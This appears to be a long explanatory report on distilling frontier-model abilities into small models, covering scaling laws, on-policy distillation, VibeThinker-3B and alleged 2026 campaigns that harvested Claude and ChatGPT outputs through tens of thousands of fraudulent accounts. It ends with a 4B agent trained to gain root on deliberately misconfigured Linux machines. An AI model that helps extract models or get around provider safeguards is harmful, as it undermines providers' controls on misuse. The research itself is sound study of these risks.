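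These figures are consistent with a capacity gap that closes as students grow, but size can't explain all of them. OpenAI's open 120B model was a worse teacher than the 4B model for every student, including the 14B one. The best teachers for the 3B and 4B students were Qwen models, like the students, so a shared style may have helped. The results table has no scores from before training, so it doesn't show how much any teacher improved a student, only how the teachers rank. The base model also mattered. With R1 as the teacher, the 4B student, from a newer generation of Qwen, scored 26 points higher than the 3B one. Even with its best teacher, the 4B student scored 29 points below R1.

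Yang and colleagues also proposed a way to predict which solutions will suit a student before paying for the training. For each token $k$ in a solution, they calculate its surprisal $s_k$, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives it, and its rank $r_k$, which is its place in the student's list of likely next tokens. The rank-surprisal ratio compares the totals for the whole solution:

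$$\mathrm{RSR} = \frac{\sum_k r_k}{\sum_k s_k}$$

A lower ratio is better. If the student ranks a token first with a probability of 90 per cent, the ratio is 1/0.105, or about 9.5, and the student learns almost nothing from it. A token in fiftieth place with a probability of 0.1 per cent has a ratio of about 7.2 and may be too unfamiliar to learn from. A token in second place with a probability of 10 per cent has a ratio of only 0.9. The student would probably not have written it, but came close. Across the five students, the ratio closely tracked performance after training, with an average rank correlation of 0.86 in absolute value, where 1 would be a perfect match.

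Other studies also find that fit matters, but differ on what produces it. *Student-in-the-Loop Chain-of-Thought Distillation via Generation-Time Selection* (2026) found that a 1.5B mathematics student learned more from a 32B teacher than from 14B and 7B teachers of the same family. The student helps select the reasoning as the teacher generates it, which may make a strong teacher easier to follow. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that a 0.6B student got the most useful training signal from a copy of itself that had been shown a correct solution, while on one reading test a 1.7B student got more from an 8B teacher. These comparisons are based on how well each teacher's signal pointed towards correct answers, not on the accuracy of the finished students.

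Shorter traces are not always easier to learn from, either. *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026) compared two 8B teachers with almost identical accuracy, one of which had learned to be concise. The concise teacher's student scored 56.9 per cent and the other's 59.0, perhaps because the short solutions skipped steps that a smaller model needs. The kind of teacher can matter too. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), students with under a billion parameters learned to summarise articles from one of two 8B teachers. Those taught by a reasoning model improved by 18.7 points over the untrained model, while those taught by an ordinary chat model improved by 0.6, which is indistinguishable from zero. Without the untrained model as a baseline, the second group would have seemed to have learned successfully, only less than the first.

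Similar reversals occur in distillation during pretraining. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that Mistral Small 3.1 produced better students than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, and *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reports that making a teacher larger or training it for longer could eventually make its students worse.

*Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) reports that a small model improved more with a weaker teacher than with a stronger one. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own solution and the teacher supplies a probability for each token the student chose, so the student gets feedback on its own reasoning instead of copying someone else's. The 1.5B student initially solved 47.4 per cent of a set of competition problems. It solved 48.2 per cent after training with a 32B teacher, but 55.2 per cent when the teacher was instead a much weaker model,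 a copy of the student that had already improved through reinforcement learning.

The effect was larger for a 9B student in competitive programming. Its score rose from 7.1 to 13.6 out of 100 when it learned from an improved copy of itself, but fell below 4 with either of two stronger teachers. In both subjects, the more effective teacher assigned higher probability to the reasoning the student was already writing. Ma had not yet tested whether an unrelated teacher with that property would work as well. The mathematics teacher had also trained on the problems used for distillation.

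This kind of success is weak support for the claim that a small model can recover a frontier model's capabilities. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which companies selling closed models rarely provide. The teacher that worked was also an improved version of the student itself, and it had learned the skill without a frontier teacher. In the programming experiment, the teacher's reinforcement learning took about 747 million tokens, while distilling the improvement into a fresh copy of the student took 35 million.

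## How much teacher output a student needs

Ma's programming student needed only 35 million tokens, but its teacher was an improved copy of itself. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) measured what a student needs from a different, stronger model by running nearly 700 distillations. The students and teachers had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on between a few billion and 512 billion tokens of English web text. The students started from random weights rather than a base model, and trained on the teacher's full probabilities for every token.

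### A formula for the student's loss

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its training data. The loss here is the average cross-entropy on unseen web text, so a lower figure means better predictions of the next token. For ordinary training without a teacher, Busbridge and colleagues fitted

$$L = E + \bigl(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\bigr)^{\gamma}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters (leaving out those that convert tokens into numbers), and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$, which came out at 1.220, is the loss that no amount of size or data can remove. The other constants are $A = 3355$, $B = 18186$, $\alpha = 0.408$, $\beta = 0.431$ and $\gamma = 0.452$. For distillation, the formula becomes

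$$L_S = L_T + u\,v\,w$$

with the three factors

$$u = L_T^{-c_0}, \qquad v = \bigl(1 + \rho^{1/f_1}\bigr)^{-c_1 f_1}, \qquad w = \bigl(A' N_S^{-\alpha'} + B' D_S^{-\beta'}\bigr)^{\gamma'}$$

$L_S$ is the student's loss and $L_T$ is the teacher's. $N_S$ is the student's size, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it learns from, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss the same student would reach by ordinary training on that many tokens. The ratio $\rho = L_T/(d_1 \tilde{L}_S)$ compares the teacher's loss with $\tilde{L}_S$. The fitted constants are $A' = 2243$, $B' = 24181$, $\alpha' = 0.321$, $\beta' = 0.637$, $\gamma' = 0.764$, $c_0 = 2.549$, $c_1 = 522.6$, $f_1 = 0.090$ and $d_1 = 1.315$. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through $L_T$. Both formulas matched the measured losses to within about 1 per cent.

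For example, suppose a student with 3 billion parameters learns from 60 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7.75 billion parameters and was trained on 155 billion tokens. The first formula gives a loss of 2.00 for the teacher ($L_T$) and 2.16 for the student trained without a teacher ($\tilde{L}_S$). In the second formula, $u$, $v$ and $w$ are then 0.170, 0.377 and 1.723. Adding their product, 0.11, to $L_T$ gives the distilled student a loss of 2.11. This means it gives the correct next token a typical probability of 12.1 per cent, compared with 11.6 per cent after ordinary training.

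Ordinary training would need about 100 billion tokens to match that gain, even though it looks small. But the teacher also has to process every token, which nearly doubles the computation in this example, so the total is about the same as for ordinary training on the larger dataset.

### When ordinary training catches up

With the same teacher and more data, the advantage disappears:

| Training tokens | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, distillation |
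|---|---|---|
| 60 billion | 2.16 | 2.11 |
| 250 billion | 2.06 | 2.06 |
| 1 trillion | 2.00 | 2.04 |

By a trillion tokens (about twice the most that Busbridge and colleagues tested), the student could match its teacher by training on ordinary text, and imitating the teacher only holds it back. This point comes later with a stronger teacher or a larger student. Distillation changes how quickly a small model learns, but it doesn't change what the model's parameters can represent. With unlimited data, the first formula gives a 3B model a loss of about 1.92, and Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation from the best possible teacher leads to the same limit.

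Their results also imply that training a teacher for just one student isn't worthwhile, because ordinary training gives a better student for the same money once the cost of training the teacher is included. Someone copying a frontier model avoids that cost, since another company has already paid it.

A better teacher can also produce a worse student, which is the capacity gap already seen in reasoning students. In the formula, lowering the teacher's loss $L_T$ improves the first term but also raises the factor $u$, because a better teacher is harder to copy. For the 3B student with 60 billion tokens, a teacher with a loss of 1.6 would bring the student's loss down to 2.08, but a teacher with a loss of 1.4 would raise it to 2.12. These figures are extrapolations, because both teachers are stronger than any in the experiments, but Busbridge and colleagues did measure the reversal itself. They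 attribute it to a difference in learning ability, not in size alone, since training a teacher for longer can also make it too strong for the student.

The formula describes average performance on web text, so it is of limited use here. Most of the models scored close to chance on MMLU and school mathematics. A student trained to specialize in one kind of problem, at the expense of performance on most web text, could do much better on that problem than its average loss suggests.

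### Probabilities, text and graded attempts

A teacher's full probabilities give the student the most information, but they take up a lot of storage. The vocabulary in these experiments had 32,168 tokens, so the teacher's output for a single position takes up about 129 KB, compared with two bytes for the token. Busbridge and colleagues calculated that storing the output for their whole 2-trillion-token dataset would take 260 petabytes. Keeping only the 128 most likely tokens at each position raised the student's loss by 0.11, but mixing in some ordinary next-token training removed nearly all of that increase.

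Text takes far less storage than logits, and anyone with an account can buy it, but it is noisy. Estimating the teacher's 9 per cent probability for "Sydney" to within about one percentage point would take about 800 samples of the same sentence, while the logits give it directly. In practice a student trains on many similar sentences, so the noise partly averages out. Training on text can also distort a student's confidence. When Busbridge and colleagues trained students only on the teacher's single most likely token, the students became overconfident, and more training made this worse.

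Both methods usually have the student study text that somebody else produced. A student trained this way has seen only the teacher's well-made solutions. When it works alone and makes a mistake in the third line, it has to continue from a position that its training never covered. On-policy distillation, the method in Ma's experiments, avoids the problem because the student trains on its own attempts. A common version of the loss is

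$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\sum_t \log \frac{q(x_t \mid x_{<t})}{p(x_t \mid x_{<t})}\right]$$

where $x$ is a text written by the student, $x_t$ is its token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $q$ and $p$ are the student's and teacher's probabilities. If the student writes "Sydney" with a probability of 50 per cent and the teacher would have given it 9, that token adds $\log(0.50/0.09)$, or 1.7, to the loss. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, by contrast, the student often gets one verdict for an attempt thousands of tokens long and no indication of where it went wrong.

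Alibaba compared the two in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its developers first trained an 8B student on text from larger Qwen models. They then continued from that same point in two ways, using only mathematics and programming problems:

| Further training of the 8B student | AIME 2024 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0 | 55.6 | – |
| Reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
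| On-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

Distillation produced the better student with a tenth of the computation. That comparison counts only the GPU-hours for this last step and excludes the computation used for the teachers. The student also fell some way short of a frontier model's capabilities. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-235B-A22B, the teachers for the smaller Qwen models, scored 81.4 and 85.7 per cent on AIME 2024. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then among the strongest models, scored 92.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 84.0 per cent on GPQA Diamond, where it was about 21 points above the student. At 8 billion parameters, the student was twice the four-billion limit considered here.

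Alibaba used the same two-stage method for students of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and later researchers have worked at that scale with modest amounts of data. *Bridging Reasoning Trajectories in On-Policy Distillation via Near-Future Guidance* (2026) gave a 4B student 20,000 solutions from a 30B teacher, then had it make four attempts at each of 50,000 problems. For an amateur, hardware is a larger obstacle than data. *On-Policy Delta Distillation* (2026) used 32 H100 processors for a 4B student, eight of them only to generate the student's attempts. Generating attempts is the slow part of training. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), consulting three models instead of one about each attempt lengthened a training step by only 20 per cent.

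All of these projects used open teachers, whose probabilities anyone can read. A closed model can still grade a student's attempts with comments or a score, and a student can also train on its own attempts using only the teacher's text. *Distillation without the dark*, from Baseten, a company that rents out computing for AI, describes distilling GPT-5.2 into a 4B Qwen student with a method from Microsoft Research. A third model learns to distinguish the student's answers from GPT-5.2's, and the student earns a reward when the third model can't tell them apart. But rewarding the student for resembling the teacher could revive the problem of 2023, when students learned to sound like ChatGPT without becoming as accurate.

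### The campaigns of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported the largest known attempts to distil closed models. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it also accused Alibaba. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, Anthropic told two senators that people linked to Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

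| Company | Exchanges with Claude (at least) | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |
| MiniMax | 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, coding, data analysis, computer use |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, published in October by the American think tank SCSP, puts the total at at least 44.8 million. It warns that the counts are the provider's allegations and have not been independently verified.

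OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, when it told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories' work (TechInformed, *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*). In September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation, first seen in early July, to collect reasoning that its models normally withhold. OpenAI linked over 15,000 user accounts to the operation, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). It blamed people associated with Moonshot for part of the campaign but offered no hard evidence for this, as Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

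These are large datasets by the standards of published research. DeepSeek trained its R1 students on about 800,000 examples, so the alleged totals for MiniMax and Alibaba are 16 and 36 times as large. The comparison is rough because an exchange is not necessarily a training example, and a single long coding task can take many exchanges. Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to supply rewards for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's total of 150,000 exchanges is the smallest of the four, but grades on a student's own attempts might help the student more than the same number of finished answers.

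The laboratories' safety argument goes beyond the loss of safeguards. Anthropic warns that foreign companies could pass the copied abilities to military, intelligence and surveillance agencies, and that governments could use them for cyber operations and disinformation. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that a joint advisory from the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuses Chinese companies of "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" distillation on an industrial scale.

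None of the targets in Anthropic's accounts is biology or cyberattack, although coding and tool use clearly matter for cyberattacks. CNAS (2026), another American think tank, notes that a developer can target particular skills through the choice and number of prompts. So one can infer little about dangerous abilities from the volume of a campaign without also knowing its subject matter, or accepting Anthropic's claim that better general reasoning carries over to them.

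The published accounts identify no student near four billion parameters. Anthropic gives no model sizes, and most of the companies it names are known for large models such as R1. Alibaba is the exception because it also releases models small enough to run on a phone. It could train a large Qwen model on Claude's text, then use the method in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* to train a small Qwen model on the large one's full token probabilities. There is no public evidence that Alibaba has done this, and Qwen3 came out a year before the alleged campaign.

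### Does text without logits transfer enough?

Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE, doubts that distillation without logits is efficient enough to matter. If he is right, the campaigns are mainly a commercial nuisance, and the fear that they spread dangerous abilities is exaggerated.

Fort's argument has some merit. The results of Busbridge and colleagues depend on full probabilities, and even those reduced the tokens the 3B student needed by less than half. Sampled text is a weaker signal, so it's hard to see how anyone could use a chat window to transfer everything a frontier model has learned. The growing strength of Chinese models is also poor evidence against Fort because, as SCSP concedes, benchmark scores can't separate the benefits of distillation from those of the companies' own engineering.

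But for particular skills, doubts about training on text alone seem too strong. DeepSeek's 1.5B student beat GPT-4o in mathematics after training only on text, which DeepSeek chose even though it had full access to R1. Other developers make the same choice. Interconnects describes Nvidia's recent Nemotron models as largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. Training two copies of the same small student, one on a frontier model's text and the other on its logits, then testing both on held-out tasks would settle the matter, but nobody has published that comparison. OpenAI found that students learn more from exact reasoning traces than from summaries, which suggests that the content of the text matters a great deal.

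A chain of students can also partly get around the lack of logits, because only the first student has to learn from text. If that student is a large model with public weights, anyone with enough hardware can read off its probabilities and use them to train a smaller model. The smaller model would still inherit only what the first student had learned.

### The data in the base model

Counts of teacher examples leave out most of the data a student was trained on. The Qwen3 models were pretrained on about 36 trillion tokens. If all 28.8 million of Alibaba's alleged exchanges were as long as DeepSeek's training examples, they would total 154 billion tokens, less than half of 1 per cent of the pretraining data. At the same length, the 20,000 solutions given to the 4B student would total about 107 million tokens, less than 1/300,000 of its base model's pretraining data. The count of 2,000 traces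 for a 4B security agent, discussed below, also leaves out most of that model's training data.

The difference in compute between pretraining and distillation is just as large. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so pretraining an 8B model on 36 trillion tokens takes about $1.7 \times 10^{24}$ operations. An H100 running at 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 1.2 million hours. The on-policy distillation that raised the 8B Qwen student from 55 to 74 per cent on AIME took 1,800 GPU hours.

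Someone who downloads a base model does not have to pretrain it, so the low counts are a fair guide to how much teacher output it takes to add a skill to an existing model, but a poor guide to how much of the skill came from the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues note that small models need many trillions of tokens to become reasonably capable, and what those tokens contain makes an enormous difference. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* compares 4B base models before any instruction tuning or later distillation. On a set of competition mathematics problems, Google's Gemma 3 solved 26.1 per cent and Qwen3 solved 54.1 per cent. Alibaba also used earlier Qwen models to write part of Qwen3's pretraining text, so the counts of teacher examples leave out some of what its students learned from other models.

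## VibeThinker-3B: frontier scores in mathematics and coding

In June 2026, the Chinese social media company Sina Weibo released VibeThinker-3B, a small model that matched some very large ones in mathematics and programming contests. *VibeThinker-3B* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model solved 94.3 per cent of AIME 2026, compared with 94.2 per cent for DeepSeek V3.2, which has 671 billion parameters. VibeThinker-3B's base model was Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, from the generation of Qwen models before Qwen3.

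VibeThinker-3B has about 3.1 billion parameters, based on the 6.19 GB of files on WeiboAI's *VibeThinker-3B* page and two bytes per parameter, and it uses all of them on every token. If its scores hold up, they are strong evidence for the narrowest reading of the claim, that a model this small can recover a frontier model's capabilities on one family of tasks. It is unclear from the scores alone how much distillation contributed, because the training combined several methods.

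### From teachers' traces to the model's own

Xu and colleagues began with problems whose answers they could check, such as mathematics problems with reliable solutions and programming problems with tests. They rewrote these into new problems by combining concepts or changing the constraints. The new problems had no reference answers, so they had strong teacher models solve each one several times and used the most common answer as the reference.

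The teachers also supplied several complete reasoning traces for each problem. Xu and colleagues removed those with wrong answers, failed code or obviously invalid steps, along with any text that shared runs of words with the test questions. They deliberately kept different solutions to the same problem. Reinforcement learning can only reward solutions that the student produces, and a student that knows several approaches can produce a wider range of them.

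Supervised fine-tuning had two rounds. The first made five passes through all the filtered data, and the second made two passes through a harder selection, with traces of at least 5,000 tokens and problems that an earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, had got wrong in at least six of eight attempts. Throughout both rounds, the team saved copies of the student and tested how often each copy solved a problem at least once in several attempts. It then merged the weights of the best copies for each subject.

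The next stage was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the student attempted problems in mathematics, then programming, then science. Its answers could be up to 64,000 tokens long because shorter limits had damaged its ability to reason at length.

Problems that the student solved about half the time counted most. If $p$ is the share of attempts that succeed, the weight $w$ is

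$$w = e^{-\gamma D}, \qquad D = p\ln\frac{p}{0.5} + (1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{0.5}$$

$D$ measures how far $p$ is from one half, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. Xu and colleagues don't give the value of $\gamma$, so this example uses 2:

| Correct attempts out of 8 | $D$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.13 | 0.77 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.32 | 0.53 |

The weight multiplies each attempt's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. When four of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, and the weight leaves these unchanged. When only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65 and each failure's is −0.38, and the weight shrinks these to +1.41 and −0.20. The single success still counts for more than any one success in the evenly split group, but the problem as a whole has about a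 third as much influence on training as the evenly split one.

A further round of mathematics training favoured shorter correct solutions. If two correct solutions took 10,000 and 20,000 tokens, their rewards would change from 1 each to 1.2 and 0.8. Wrong answers received no reward, however short.

Xu and colleagues then collected correct solutions from the versions of the model saved after the mathematics, programming and science stages, and used them to train a single student model. They preferred solutions with a fairly high average surprisal per token, meaning ones the student was unlikely to write itself. A final round of reinforcement learning trained the model to follow instructions, such as those about format and length.

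### Single attempts and repeated attempts

The table below gives the published scores as percentages. HMMT is an American university-run contest for school students, IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), and OJBench contains competitive programming problems. The single-attempt scores are averages over many attempts, for example 64 per question for AIME and HMMT.

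| Test | VibeThinker-3B, single attempt | VibeThinker-3B, 32 attempts and self-checking | Qwen3.5-4B | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 94.3 | 97.1 | 84.0 | 94.2 | 91.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 89.3 | 95.4 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | 76.4 | 80.6 | 48.7 | 78.3 | 83.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 80.2 | – | 62.0 | 80.8 | 87.4 |
| OJBench | 38.6 | – | 23.5 | 48.4 | 58.8 |
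| GPQA Diamond | 70.2 | 72.9 | 76.2 | 82.4 | 91.9 |

On single attempts, VibeThinker-3B scores within two points of DeepSeek V3.2 on the first four tests. It comes within five points of Gemini 3 Pro only on AIME 2026, where it leads by less than one question out of 30, and AIME leaves strong models little room to differ. On OJBench, where even Gemini 3 Pro fails about 40 per cent of the problems, VibeThinker-3B trails it by 20 points. The model has therefore recovered DeepSeek V3.2's performance on most of these contests, but calling it "frontier-level" obscures a sizeable gap to Gemini 3 Pro on the harder programming problems.

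Xu and colleagues also tested the model on eight LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026. Each contest had four problems, and the model attempted each one four times. LeetCode accepted 123 of the 128 submissions, compared with 122 for GPT-5.2, 111 for Claude Opus 4.6 and all 128 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Four of the five failures came in one contest, where several other models also had exactly four failures, so they may all have failed the same hard problem on every attempt. With only 32 problems, a difference of a few submissions means very little.

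These contests are too recent to have been in the base model's pretraining data. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) made the same argument for the team's earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, whose base came out in September 2024, before the 2025 contests on which the model did well. But this doesn't rule out leaks through data that the team collected later. A filter that looks for shared runs of words can also miss a reworded question, and the team reworded questions to make some of its training data. The LeetCode result is more reassuring because those contests ended only two weeks before the report came out, though the model had practised heavily on the same kind of question.

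The higher scores in the third column come from a method called Claim-Level Reliability Assessment. The model makes 32 attempts at a problem and picks out five important claims from each. It then tries to confirm or refute every claim. If $v_m$ is 1 for a claim that passes and 0 for one that fails, the attempt's reliability is

$$r = \left(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{m=1}^{5} v_m\right)^5$$

An attempt whose claims all pass scores 1, and one with a single failed claim scores 0.33. The final answer is the one whose attempts have the highest total score. Three attempts that agreed on an answer and had no failed claims (a total of 3) would beat nine that agreed on a different answer but had one failed claim each (a total of 2.95).

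Self-checking removed about half of the model's errors on AIME 2026 but less than a tenth of its errors on GPQA Diamond. This makes sense if many of the science errors come from missing facts, since the checker has the same weights as the model and so lacks the same facts. Repeated attempts also help less when they all go wrong in the same way, a problem described in the title of *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026). Comparing these scores with a rival's single attempts is unfair because the rival could have had 32 attempts too.

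Checking and revising can help with full proofs as well as short answers. In December 2026, Sina's *刚刚，面壁智能开源端侧新王炸！2.5B 的速度，IMO & CMO 金牌的脑子* (2026) reported that MiniCPM5, a model from the Chinese company ModelBest, scored 32 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, three points above the gold-medal line. It writes a proof, looks for weak steps, corrects them and checks again. MiniCPM5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.5 billion active parameters, but its 15 billion total parameters put it well over the four-billion limit. It can still run on an iPhone 18 Pro Max in about 3 GB of memory by loading sub-networks only when it needs them, so the limit is a less reliable guide to what fits on a phone than it used to be.

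### Does reasoning take fewer parameters than knowledge?

Xu and colleagues explain their results with their Parametric Compression-Coverage Hypothesis. Solving a problem with a checkable answer involves searching for an approach, respecting constraints, correcting errors and combining steps. The same procedures work on many problems, so a model might store them in relatively few parameters. Broad knowledge consists of a huge number of separate facts and concepts, and knowing one usually doesn't help much with the others. On this view, a 3B model can reason roughly as well as a model hundreds of times larger, but can't know as much.

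Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI and Tesla, had proposed something similar a year earlier. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* (2025) covered his post on 27 June 2025, in which he predicted a race to build a "cognitive core". *Andrej Karpathy on LLM cognitive deficits* quotes his description of it as a model with a few billion parameters that "maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability". A few weeks before his post, *A Technique of Pure Reason* had proposed much the same idea under the name "pure-reasoner".

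Unlike VibeThinker-3B, Karpathy's core would look up facts in an external memory. According to Pixelbrix's *Karpathy in 2026*, he expects that about one billion parameters could be enough if the training data is good and the model has such a memory. At best, VibeThinker-3B tests whether a small model can reason well. It doesn't test whether such a model can identify what to look up and interpret what it finds.

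Sean Goedecke, a software engineer who blogs about AI, doubts that reasoning and knowledge separate so cleanly. A model may learn a technique through examples and lose it if it loses the examples. Good reasoning may also depend on broad abstractions. Goedecke cites Anthropic research in which a question about dogs activated only a "dog" pattern in a small model, while a large model also had recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If small models have no room for such abstractions, a strong cognitive core may be impossible.

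VibeThinker-3B weakens the second objection, at least for contest problems. It is weaker evidence about the first, because contest mathematics has a fairly limited stock of techniques and the model was trained on many examples of them. Someone reasoning about an unfamiliar piece of software or a failed experiment has to draw on a much wider range of cases.

The evidence that knowledge needs more parameters comes mainly from GPQA Diamond, and it is weaker than it looks. Qwen3.5-4B is only slightly larger than VibeThinker-3B, and it scored 10 to 28 points lower on the mathematics tests in the table but 6 points higher on GPQA Diamond. Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-reasoning-plus scored 81.9 per cent, and LongCat Flash, with 560 billion parameters, scored 81.5. So training clearly has a large effect on the score. Reasoning also helps on the test, which would explain how post-training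 raised VibeThinker-1.5B from 16.4 per cent, below chance, to 46.7.

The base model could also account for part of the gap. When VibeThinker-1.5B did worse at programming than at mathematics, the team blamed its base model, which was pretrained mostly on mathematical text. The 3B model's base specialises in code, so a base of the same size with more science in its pretraining data might have done better on GPQA Diamond.

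The 3B VibeThinker model scored 23.5 points higher than the 1.5B model on GPQA Diamond and 17.0 points higher on AIME 2025, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size because the base model and the training also changed. A proper test would apply the same training to base models of several sizes from one family and check whether contest scores level off at a smaller size than scores on plain factual questions. Xu and colleagues have mostly illustrated the hypothesis rather than tested it, though it is plausible, and direct measurements of how many facts a parameter can store support the part about factual knowledge.

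### What outside checks have found

In *VibeThinker-3B and the Strength of Post-Training*, an outside reading of the report, Sebastian Raschka considers the scores impressive for a model of this size. But he notes that Weibo produced them itself and took its rivals' scores from published reports, leaderboards and other official records. The models therefore weren't all tested under the same conditions.

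Published scores for the same model can differ widely. The 2025 paper on VibeThinker-1.5B lists DeepSeek's 1.5B student at 15.9 per cent on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek reported 33.8. Nothing suggests an error of that size in the 3B model's mathematics scores, but gaps of two or three points between models are too small to rank them.

No formal independent evaluation seems to have appeared in the six months since the release. A handful of informal user reports suggest that the model is a specialist. In *It's a very strong model for what it is trained! Bravo!*, codingquark-personal reported that it did exceptionally well on hard programming problems of the kind it was trained for. Another user asked it to write linear algebra routines based on research papers and called the results an "absolute disaster" next to those of Qwen3.5-4B. A third asked for a browser version of the board game gomoku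 and got a poor result. In its replies, WeiboAI accepted the criticism and said that the release was aimed at competitive programming and other checkable tasks, not at general software work.

The complaints are anecdotes, and both users ran compressed versions of the model, which may have made it worse. But the user with the linear algebra task compressed Qwen3.5-4B more heavily, to 4 bits per parameter compared with 8 for VibeThinker-3B. This result is roughly what one would expect from a model trained on contests, and it is the closest thing to a test on a kind of task that the training left out.

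VibeThinker-3B also can't use tools, such as a search engine or a program that runs its code. Raschka notes that its developers never trained it to. One user, writing under *A masterpiece*, tried to add the ability by fine-tuning on a single graphics card, but the resulting model was prone to overthinking. The lack of tool use is a serious limit for the safety question, because finding and exploiting flaws in real software requires running programs, reading the results and changing course. Solving a self-contained puzzle in one long answer doesn't demonstrate any of these abilities.

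The limit probably comes more from training than from size. Nanbeige, another Chinese developer, reports that its Nanbeige4.1-3B can work through more than 500 rounds of tool use on a complex problem. Its successor, Nanbeige4.2-3B, was designed for office and coding tasks that need many steps, though the 3 billion count excludes the parameters that convert tokens into numbers. Both accounts come from the developer, and neither shows frontier performance on such tasks, but they suggest that a 3B model can learn to use tools.

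### How much the teachers contributed

Xu and colleagues do not report Qwen2.5-Coder-3B's scores before they trained it or after each stage of training. As Raschka points out, they also didn't repeat the training with one stage removed at a time, so nobody can say how much of the final score came from the teachers' traces, the reinforcement learning or the self-distillation.

The earlier model, VibeThinker-1.5B, was built on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. DeepSeek used the same base for its smallest R1 student, which it trained only on text generated by R1. The table gives the scores from the VibeThinker-1.5B paper, in per cent.

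| Test | Base model | DeepSeek's 1.5B student | VibeThinker-1.5B | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 28.5 | 80.3 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 4.3 | 22.7 | 74.4 | 70.0 |
| HMMT 2025 | 0.6 | 13.6 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 55.9 | 65.9 |

The base model could hardly do these tasks when simply asked, so post-training made an enormous difference. Fine-tuning on R1's answers produced only a modest part of it. VibeThinker-1.5B went much further from the same starting point and passed R1 itself in mathematics, at a cost of about $7,800 for 3,900 GPU-hours. (That figure doesn't cover pretraining the base model, and Weibo has not published one for the 3B model.)

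The two students differed in the traces they learned from as well as in reinforcement learning, and Weibo had ten more months of open data and better teachers to draw on. Researchers at Berkeley applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek's student to make DeepScaleR, which scored 43.1 per cent on AIME 2024. That closed less than a third of the gap between DeepSeek's student and VibeThinker-1.5B, so the choice of traces probably mattered a good deal too.

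Xu and colleagues distilled VibeThinker-3B in part from unnamed "strong teacher models". They kept the teachers' complete reasoning, which companies with closed models typically hide, so at least some of the teachers were probably open. The model's scores can't be attributed to copying one frontier model, and a frontier laboratory might not have prevented them by hiding its reasoning traces. Once the model could solve some of the problems itself, automatically checking its answers was enough to keep it improving. This works for contest mathematics and for code with tests, but not for questions that only an experiment can answer.

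## A 4B agent trained for one security task

In *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 4B to use tools, which VibeThinker-3B had not been trained to do. The resulting agent tries to gain administrator rights on Linux machines that the researchers deliberately misconfigured.

The model is right at the four-billion limit. Qwen, the Alibaba team that built it, counts 4.0 billion parameters, or 3.6 billion without those that convert tokens into numbers.

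### The task and the training

The agent starts with an ordinary user account on a machine it has never seen. It must become root, the Linux administrator, by finding and exploiting a mistake in the machine's setup. It can run commands and test any passwords it finds. A program checks whether the agent can provide a random secret that only root can read, so the agent cannot pass by falsely claiming success.

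Normann and colleagues measured effort in rounds. A round is one response from the model plus all the commands in that response. If $H_i$ is the round in which run $i$ first reaches root (or infinity if it never does), the success rate within $r$ rounds over $N$ runs is

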